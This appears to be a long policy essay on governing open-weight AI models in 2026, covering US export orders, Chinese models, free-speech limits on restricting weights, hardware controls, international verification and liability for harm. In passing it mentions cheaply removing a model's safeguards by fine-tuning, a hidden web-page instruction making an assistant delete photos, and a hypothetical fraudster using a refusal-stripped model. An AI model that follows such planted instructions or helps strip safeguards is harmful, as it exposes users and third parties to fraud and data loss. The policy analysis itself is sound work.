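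The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, and the Commerce Department does not currently enforce the entry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Tech Policy Press says open weights were treated leniently because nobody can contain them after publication. That is a sensible reason not to require licences for copies already in circulation. But the exception also created an odd incentive, since a company could need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign partner but not to publish them for anyone to download.

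### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that this included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department worried that someone might have found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

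The order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The Harvard Law Review calls it a secret letter, issued without warning, and notes that the law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets a reply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

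The case shows that the US government can cut off public access to a powerful model overnight, but only while the developer controls every copy.

The order might still be a precedent for stopping an open release before it happens. An article in Lawfare argues that export law fits weights better than it fits access to a running model, because the weights are the technology itself. Posting them online sends them to every foreign person at once. The Commerce Department could therefore send a similar letter to an American developer a week before a planned release, with a better argument than it had against Anthropic. No court has ruled on such an order, and the developer could reply that the law has traditionally not restricted published technology.

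The June order also had a drawback, because it gave other developers an excellent sales argument. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run anywhere. A leading Japanese laboratory advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these launches as responses to the order, but it can hardly have caused them, since training takes much longer than a few days.

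### The dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on many tasks. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that the model's coding ability, low cost, open weights and lack of guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the alarm had revived plans from the previous year. Its anonymous sources described four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

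- putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
- issuing an executive order that let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach;
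- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four. Some of them had since left the government, and those most worried about China had become more influential.

Calling all of these measures bans obscures their differences. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads a free file sends it almost nothing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" to use export controls against imports. The liability order would have been better targeted, since it would have applied to businesses that run the models and can check them. But hardly any company could honestly guarantee that a large AI model is secure, so the order might have had the effect of a ban.

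Senior officials then accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had copied Fable 5 through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights and ordinary distillation but attacked covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom *Regulate, Don't Ban* quotes, thought Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to have affected Kimi K3. Even if the charge were true, it would be an argument about property, because a stolen model is no more dangerous to the public than an honestly trained one with the same abilities.

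### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, companies published the letter that compared open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s. It eventually had more than 230 signatories. The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, create competition and save customers from depending on one supplier. It admits that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

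The signatories would gain from the policy they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Microsoft, Amazon and many of the smaller signatories sell computing power or build products on other companies' models. All of these companies benefit from cheaper models.

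Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign the letter. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's sources said that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. But OpenAI, which is also a leading closed laboratory, signed the letter.

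On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by the company that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither of his two concerns. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, which it could do without publishing the model. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but legitimate American companies are unlikely to do so.

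Amodei instead supported keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting the public would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

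Amodei's argument against the ban is persuasive about misuse, but it does not address officials' fear of hidden flaws in models that American companies rely on, which would affect legitimate businesses. Anthropic also has an interest in the measures he prefers. Stopping distillation would protect its models from imitators, and chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals. Anthropic could probably afford compulsory testing more easily than a small developer could, though Amodei would exempt less capable models. These interests do not make him wrong about biology, where the letter offers little more than an analogy with software.

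### What came of it

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, while the debate in Washington continued. In early August, the Trump administration completed its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. It relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which one Axios source said China "doesn't care about".

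On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the administration had not listed any over distillation. Trade diplomacy may be part of the reason. In June, Malay Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that the United States had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tension with Beijing.

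Private companies and government buyers did more than the executive branch. According to Zhou, Anthropic changed its service to make distillation harder, for example by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Bans on government purchases also continued, but an ordinary American company could still download and use Kimi K3.

Little of this episode happened in public, which is its most troubling aspect for accountability. Officials drafted and dropped the 2025 measures in private, and the White House does not plan to publish its framework. Developers and users can't easily challenge a rule that officials have neither adopted nor ruled out.

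### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, an order not to publish would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

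The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to export encryption programs, and posting the code online counted as export. In 1999, a federal appeals court in California held that this was an unlawful prior restraint because source code is a form of expression. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before a final ruling. In 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001, the appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

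Weights seem closer to the DVD program. Programmers write source code for other people to read, whereas an automated process sets the weights and nobody can read them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights for the same reason. But researchers study weights to understand how models work and share them so that others can check the results. A court could decide that publishing weights is partly speech and still allow a narrow restriction on dangerous abilities.

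The government's reason would then be crucial. An order blocking a Chinese model because it repeats the Communist Party's views would target those views and almost certainly fail, whereas an order blocking a model because it can help design a virus would target what the model does. A ban on downloads would also be vulnerable because the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information from abroad. Sharma likewise doubts that a true download ban would be lawful.

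A licensing system could borrow its safeguards from the Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland*, which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove its case there. A similar system for weights would need at least these protections:

- **Published criteria:** the law names the dangerous abilities and the tests for them, so that a developer can tell whether it needs a licence.
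- **A short deadline:** the agency decides within, say, 30 days, and the developer may publish if it does not.
- **A burden on the government:** the agency has to persuade a judge that the release is dangerous, and the developer doesn't have to prove that it is safe.
- **Secret evidence that somebody can contest:** the judge sees the full test results, and the developer's lawyers and experts can get clearance to do so too.
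- **An expiry date:** the ban ends after a fixed period unless the agency shows that the danger remains.

A short delay is easier to justify for model weights than for most publications, because a court can allow a release later but cannot undo one. Repeated extensions should not make the delay indefinite.

The June order would be a poor model for such a system. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government imposed compulsory approval without published criteria, only days after an executive order had disclaimed any such requirement. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of the company's models. A company in that position has reason to suspect retaliation, whatever the government's real motive, and published criteria would help a court determine whether the suspicion is correct.

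Even a lawful prior restraint can fail. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others published much the same information.

### Buytaert's test, applied to Kimi K3

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert would allow a government to block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. The government would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just send people to another country or website for the same thing. Buytaert defines "catastrophic" as mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, and excludes ordinary fraud and abuse.

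Kimi K3 is a good test case because Moonshot offered it as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights. On the seventh day, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so a government had official evidence while there was still time to block the release.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gave it a way in.

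The American models had their safeguards switched off for these tests, so GLM-5.2 is the fairer comparison for judging what an ordinary criminal would gain from Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was a real improvement on GLM-5.2, but breaking into a small company with no active defenders is well short of a catastrophe. On the evidence about hacking, Kimi K3 does not meet Buytaert's first condition.

The assessment did not cover biology. Buytaert's rule requires clear evidence of danger, so a government that had not tested for biological risks would have to allow the release. The rule protects developers from vague suspicion, but it also benefits those that make testing difficult. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A government that adopted Buytaert's rule would therefore need a separate power to demand access before publication.

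Whether blocking Kimi K3 would have reduced the danger depends on which government did it. The United States could have ordered Hugging Face not to carry the model, but Moonshot could have posted the weights on ModelScope the same day. China could have stopped the release with one order to Moonshot, but GLM-5.2 would have remained available to anyone willing to use a slightly weaker model. Kimi K3 meets neither condition for the United States and fails at least the first for China, so letting Moonshot publish it was right under this test.

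More capable models would make the condition about catastrophe easier to meet, but the condition about effectiveness would still be hard to meet. Suppose laboratories in three countries were each about to publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Each government could truthfully say that blocking its own laboratory would only send people to the other two, so none would act. One partial solution is to count delay as a benefit, because a few extra months might let vaccine makers or software companies prepare. A complete solution would require the three governments to act together.

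### China's draft export list

Beijing has more power over open weights than Washington does because the developers it can give orders to lead in open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

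The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. This resembles the American exception for published weights and has the same practical basis, since export officials cannot stop people from copying a model that is already public, such as Kimi K3. The treatment of future models is less certain. The draft promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer might need a licence to publish a new model that used a listed technology. China would then be able to veto releases by most of the leading open-weight laboratories before publication. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

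The U.S. Commerce Department's June order restricted foreigners' access to models that never left Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft does nearly the opposite, restricting transfer of the technology but not that kind of access. China's approach is more relevant to open models, because control is lost when somebody hands over the weights.

The veto would improve safety only if officials used it for that purpose. A ministry could instead block a release to keep a commercial advantage, or approve a dangerous one to win customers abroad. Foreign users would have no forum for objections. Sharma argues that countries that build on Chinese models depend less on the weights they already have than on the next release, which Beijing could withhold. Singapore, for example, now builds its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

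### Moving the risk out of sight

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's federal district, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments are trying to control the wrong thing. If they restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, he says, people will get the models through unofficial channels, foreign providers or smugglers. Regulators would then see less, and the danger might be much the same.

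His best evidence is that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is weaker support, because employees who paste work into a public chatbot have little in common with a group looking for a dangerous model. Neither figure measures how many people the restrictions deterred.

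Gomes also raises a question of fairness. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, so adapting an open one is their most realistic way to have AI they control. A restriction that has little effect on a large American company could leave a poorer country dependent on foreign servers.

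One proposal would put the controls into the hardware. A specially designed chip could produce a signed record of the job it was running (attestation), and would not run its part of a very large job unless an authority had registered that job. Secure areas inside the chip could keep weights encrypted while a model ran, so that the machine's owner could not copy them. Weights could then circulate widely, with supervision wherever people used a lot of computing power.

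This seems promising for training, because an open AGI would probably need an enormous cluster and very few companies make the chips for one. It is much less convincing for stopping misuse of published weights. Gomes himself cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. To catch a job that small, the chips would have to report on almost everything people do with their computers. He accepts that civil liberties and the millions of older chips already in use are serious problems. Older chips would be enough for many small models, and people could keep using them for years.

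Hardware controls would therefore work best for models too large to run on private machines, such as Kimi K3 today. But developers keep producing smaller models that match the large ones of a year or two earlier, so the controls would only temporarily limit access to any given level of ability.

### What an international body could verify

Chip controls in one country would push buyers towards chips from another, so Gomes wants an international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2026, Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort on the pace of AI development. Amodei, who signed it, wrote in his own statement on open weights that testing would have to be global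 to be effective. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with what a country has declared. Weights have no such conservation law: a developer can copy them without anything going missing from the original. An AI inspectorate would have to choose claims that it could actually check:

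| Claim | How inspectors could check it | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A country has declared its large computing clusters | Chip sales records, electricity use, satellite images and site visits | Smuggled chips spread over many small sites |
| A training run stayed below an agreed size | Signed records from the chips, compared with the cluster's logs | Work on chips that cannot produce such records |
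| A developer tested a model before publishing it | Repeating the tests on the developer's premises, including hostile fine-tuning | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| The published model is the one that inspectors tested | Comparing the file hashes | Nothing, if the files are identical |
| Nobody is misusing the model | No reliable method | Almost all private use |

Three of these checks take place before publication, and for an open model they would be more useful than anything inspectors could do later. An inspectorate could also help persuade the three governments that each refuse to act alone. If inspectors confirmed that all three laboratories were withholding their weights, each government would know that its own restraint was having an effect.

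Such a body would need access to developers' most valuable secrets, so a country might fear that inspectors from a rival would steal the weights. Inspectors could reduce that risk by testing models on the developer's own computers and taking away only the results. A body without both the United States and China would have little to inspect, because the two countries hold so much of the world's computing power. It would also have trouble finding a model that an army had trained in secret, though the computing cluster would be harder to hide than the weights.

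## Assigning liability when harm occurs

Someone harmed by a published model usually has to sue to get compensation, either for negligence or under product liability law. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant was careless. Under product liability law, even a careful manufacturer can lose if its product was unsafe.

### What a victim must prove in negligence

The details vary, but in the United States and other common-law countries the victim has to prove four things:

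- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to protect people like the victim from this kind of harm.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the harm, and the connection is not too remote.
- **Damage:** the victim suffered a loss that courts compensate.

The victims in the Heron case would have trouble establishing damage, because they lost only money. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but seldom make a merely careless stranger pay for a purely financial loss. Claims against the laboratory, the host and the firm could fail for this reason alone, although the fraudster is still liable for deceit. A patient injured because an intruder had shut down a hospital's computers would not have this problem.

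In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for deciding breach. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $100,000 test would have removed a 5% chance of a $10 million fraud. P × L is $500,000, so skipping the test was careless. Courts rarely use actual numbers, and nobody can estimate P for a new model with much confidence. But the formula shows why a developer should take more care as its models become more capable and the possible losses grow.

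The actors compare as follows, with their position under the EU's new product liability rules in the last column:

| Actor | Duty and breach | Causation | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Careless if it did not test a tampered version or hid known weaknesses | Difficult, because other people's decisions came in between | Liable for a defective model it supplied commercially |
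| Adapter | Careless if it did not retest the safeguards, and worse if it removed them to help criminals | Easier, because experts can test the change | Liable if it substantially modified the model and supplied it commercially |
| Host | Perhaps careless if it ignored complaints, but it may have immunity | The victim must show that removing the model would have stopped this user | Liable only in limited cases |
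| Deployer | Careless if it did not test the product or ignored signs of abuse | Fairly direct, with its own logs as evidence | Liable for the whole product, including the model |
| User | Deliberate wrongdoing, or carelessness by a business | Direct | Normally none, because a user does not supply the product |

### Causation after someone changes the model

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the breach. The Heron laboratory was careless to test only the guarded model. But other free models were probably about as good at fraud, so the laboratory could reasonably have published Heron even after proper testing. The fraud would still have happened, so the carelessness did not cause it, and the claim fails. To succeed, the victims need to show that proper testing would have led a careful laboratory to change Heron, delay it or keep it private.

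Open weights make part of this easier to investigate, because an expert can run the fraudster's requests on the original model, the altered version, and the best models that were free at the time. If the original complies, removing the refusals made no difference. If only the altered version can do the job, both the developer and the adapter contributed. If another free model does it equally well, the developer can argue that the fraudster would have used that one instead. But the expert has to know which model to test and needs the requests, which may exist only on the fraudster's computer.

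The size of the modification also affects who should be liable. An adapter who trains a model on thousands of stolen bank letters gives it a new skill, while one who removes its refusals with little effort only exposes a skill the developer gave it.

The victim also has to show that the harm was not too remote. Someone whose carelessness made a deliberate crime possible is often not liable for the resulting harm. American courts make an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that fails to fix the locks on its guests' doors can still be liable for a burglary. Testing a model with its refusals removed is a precaution against criminals, so the exception should apply to a developer that skips it. The developer need only have foreseen that kind of harm, not the particular fraud.

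Foreseeability alone cannot be enough for liability, because every developer can foresee some fraud. A court should also ask whether the release noticeably increased the risk of harm. If the developer avoided finding out, the court should judge it by what a reasonable test would have shown.

### The EU's revised directive

The European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting it into national law. The directive applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, so the old rules cover that release, but if a company builds Kimi K3 into a new product in 2027, the new rules will cover that product.

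The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but does not mention model weights. Since it excludes mere information, a developer could argue that a file of numbers is not a product. That argument would probably fail because weights, unlike the text of an e-book, control what a running system does.

The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This should help people harmed by AI, since they do not have to explain how the system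 works, but it does not help a victim who cannot find out which model was involved.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. It does not cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. So Heron's victims could not use the directive to recover their savings, and the hospital could not claim either, though an injured patient might.

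### Free software and the companies that use it

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to an open repository does not change this, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt. A supplier loses the exemption if it charges for the software or takes users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

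The directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge, so giving software away can still count as commercial supply. Sharma describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to attract customers to its cloud service. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Both companies would struggle to claim that their releases were non-commercial, and Moonshot's licence may be too restrictive to qualify for the exemption anyway. The exemption should mainly protect universities, volunteers and hobbyists. Unfortunately, it would probably also protect the anonymous person who adapted Heron if they earned nothing from it, although negligence and criminal law would still apply.

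A company that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Suppose a university gives away a medical model, a company puts it into an app for calculating drug doses, and an error injures a patient. The company, not the university, has to compensate the patient. The company therefore has good reason to test the model before using it. If the university had supplied the model commercially, the patient could sue either the university or the company for the full amount.

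A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so the usual disclaimer that software comes "as is" will not protect the manufacturer. A warning also does not make an unsafe product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing every imaginable problem in the model card.

### Misuse and modification under the directive

If an attacker exploits a defect in a product, the manufacturer is still fully liable to the victim. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page might make an AI assistant delete a family's photographs. If the assistant should have resisted the instruction, its manufacturer cannot reduce the compensation by blaming the attacker.

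The hospital attack is different because the model did what its user wanted. The European Parliament and Council's examples of foreseeable misuse involve inattentive workers and children, and elsewhere they describe foreseeable use as "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A court would therefore probably not call a model defective just because it helped a criminal. The directive offers far more to people harmed by accidental faults than to victims of deliberate misuse, the main worry about open weights.

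Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. Read literally, this could reward carelessness. If a developer records that people will remove its model's refusals, the removal may not count as substantial, whereas a developer that never considered the possibility can point to whoever removed them as the new manufacturer. The preamble has a broader definition that does not require the change to be unforeseen, and courts should follow it.

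The original developer also has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. Liability may then depend on whether the model was already defective at release because anyone could cheaply remove its refusals.

People harmed by a foreign manufacturer's product can sue the manufacturer's importer or authorised representative in the EU. Since the AI Act exempts many providers of open models from appointing a representative, some victims may have no European defendant except the deployer. If no responsible business in the EU can be identified, a victim can ask a host that acts as a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The host is liable only if it does neither within a month of the request. Platforms that only connect buyers and sellers have even more protection.

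### National laws and the gap for fraud

The EU product liability directive takes effect through national laws, and several countries will miss the deadline for passing them. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by September 2026, and twelve other countries as having drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German government's draft kept the exemption for non-commercial open-source software, according to heise online's *Update for liability law*. On 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*). France and Ireland had not published drafts by September, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026).

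If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company, but may be able to claim compensation from the state. Covington (2025) expects national laws to differ meaningfully where the directive leaves governments a choice. For example, a country may make manufacturers liable for some defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

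Victims of fraud will still depend mostly on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. Brando Benifei, an Italian member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

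### The American position

In the United States, most of these claims come under state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where her claim concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas the app expressed. The judge also allowed her to pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle. Character.AI's service was proprietary, but a victim could make a similar argument against a developer whose open model was part of someone else's app. That claim would be harder to win, because the mother alleged that Google had been closely involved with Character.AI, while a developer that publishes weights may never have heard of the app.

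Two copyright rulings from 2025 on open-weight models give little guidance on who should pay when someone uses a model to hurt a third person. In June, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta against authors whose books it had used to train Llama. In November, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

Hosts have a defence that the other actors generally lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. It usually applies even after the service has received a complaint, so the host of Heron-Free might be immune despite ignoring two complaints. But in the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly.

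Section 230 may not cover every claim about a model. The host's defence is helped by the fact that an uploader provides the weights. But weights also run as software, and in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a claim against Snapchat over the design of one of its own features to go ahead. A host that runs the model on its own servers would have a weaker defence than one that only stores the file, because running the model helps to produce the harmful output.

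In September 2026, Sharma wrote that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Officials had dropped a similar plan in 2025. Such an order could, for example, impose conditions on companies that sell to the government, but it could not repeal Section 230. Victims would probably need Congress to give them a new right to sue. The order would also be an odd way to compensate people, since American models can cause the same injuries. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a broader law that would treat AI systems as products.

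### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose the fraudster runs Heron-Free at home, so no firm is involved, and the victims lose $10 million. Suppose also that proper testing would have led the laboratory to hold Heron back, and that the court allows compensation for financial losses. The court divides the fault among four parties, but the fraudster has spent the money and nobody can find the adapter.

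| | Share of fault | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50% | $0 of $5 million | $0 |
| Adapter | 25% | $0 of $2.5 million | $0 |
| Host | 15% | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Developer | 10% | $1 million | $4 million |
| **Victims recover** | | **$2.5 million** | **$10 million** |

Under joint liability, the victims can demand the full $10 million from either the host or the laboratory, and whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. The last column assumes that the court divides the missing $7.5 million between them in proportion to their fault, so the laboratory pays four times its own share. Many American states compromise, for example by imposing joint liability only on a defendant with at least half the fault. Under that rule, the victims would again recover only $2.5 million.

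The choice between joint liability and liability limited to each party's share would matter more if Section 230 protected the host. If each party owed only its share, the victims would recover $1 million, all of it from the laboratory. Under joint liability, the laboratory could owe the whole $10 million even though it bore a tenth of the fault.

The rule also affects what developers do before publishing. A $100,000 test that would remove a 5% chance of this fraud is worth $500,000 to society. If the laboratory would owe only its $1 million share, the test saves it an average of $50,000, so the laboratory has a financial reason to skip it. Under joint liability, the laboratory would owe $4 million, so the test saves it an average of $200,000 and is worth doing.

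Joint liability can also discourage useful releases. A university that cannot rule out a 5% chance of owing $4 million may keep its model private, even if the public benefit of releasing it would far exceed the expected harm. A company with no assets can publish anything, because it could not pay damages anyway. Joint liability therefore falls hardest on organisations that publish under their real names and keep enough money to pay.

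### Whether to protect open developers

Nobel and colleagues argue that open developers should never face stricter liability than closed ones. Open developers cannot control what distant users do, and may earn nothing from the model to pay a judgement with. Their transparency also exposes them to lawsuits, because a victim's lawyers can find faults more easily in an open model than in a secret one. Nobel and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, for holding developers responsible for later modifications. That criticism has some force, but the final version of the bill required reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, which is close to what negligence law already requires.

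The case against special protection is that publishing is voluntary and the victims did not agree to bear the risk. Many open-weight developers are large companies that expect to profit indirectly. If the law protected every open release, a company with a dangerous model could reduce its liability by giving the model away.

A safe harbour, a rule that protects defendants who meet certain conditions, could balance these concerns. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in 2025 for AI that professionals such as doctors use, if developers publish information about their models. For open weights, a better safe harbour would require the developer to test a tampered version, publish the model's known weaknesses and record why the release was acceptable. A developer that did this honestly would not be liable for misuse by strangers. The protection should not cover recklessness, or a model whose tests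 showed it made catastrophic harm much easier.

Outside the safe harbour, it would be fair to hold commercial developers and hosts jointly liable, and non-commercial developers liable only for their own share. Nobel and colleagues would likewise give small organisations more protection than large ones. But a small laboratory can publish a very dangerous model, so its size should affect how much it pays for ordinary harm, but not whether it has to test the model.

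Nobel and colleagues also propose a "duty to inquire" for those who use open models. A business would not have to carry out a full technical audit, but it could face greater liability if it ignored a risk described in the model card, especially in a high-risk use such as medicine. This would give developers a reason to describe weaknesses frankly, though the duty should not let them pass responsibility to customers by publishing a long list of warnings.

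### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance would let a developer replace a small chance of ruin with a regular payment. An insurer could demand tests before covering a release and charge more for a riskier one. But insurers have little experience to use in setting prices, and they cannot monitor copies that people run privately. One flaw could also lead to thousands of claims at once, which is difficult for an insurer to absorb. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

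Liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable. It would not cover an uninsured fraudster's share of the damages, or help when nobody can identify the model involved. Vinicius Santana Gomes observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial actors incentives but does not deal with non-commercial misuse.

A compensation fund can pay victims without finding anyone at fault. The EU directive allows countries to use such schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. That provision concerns defective products, so compensating victims of AI fraud would require a broader scheme. Since 1988, the United States has had a fund for certain vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. Nobody can count the copies of an open model, so a similar levy would have to fall on something measurable, such as large training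 runs or the revenue of companies that run models for customers. The fund should be able to recover its payments from negligent developers, so that developers still have an incentive to be careful.

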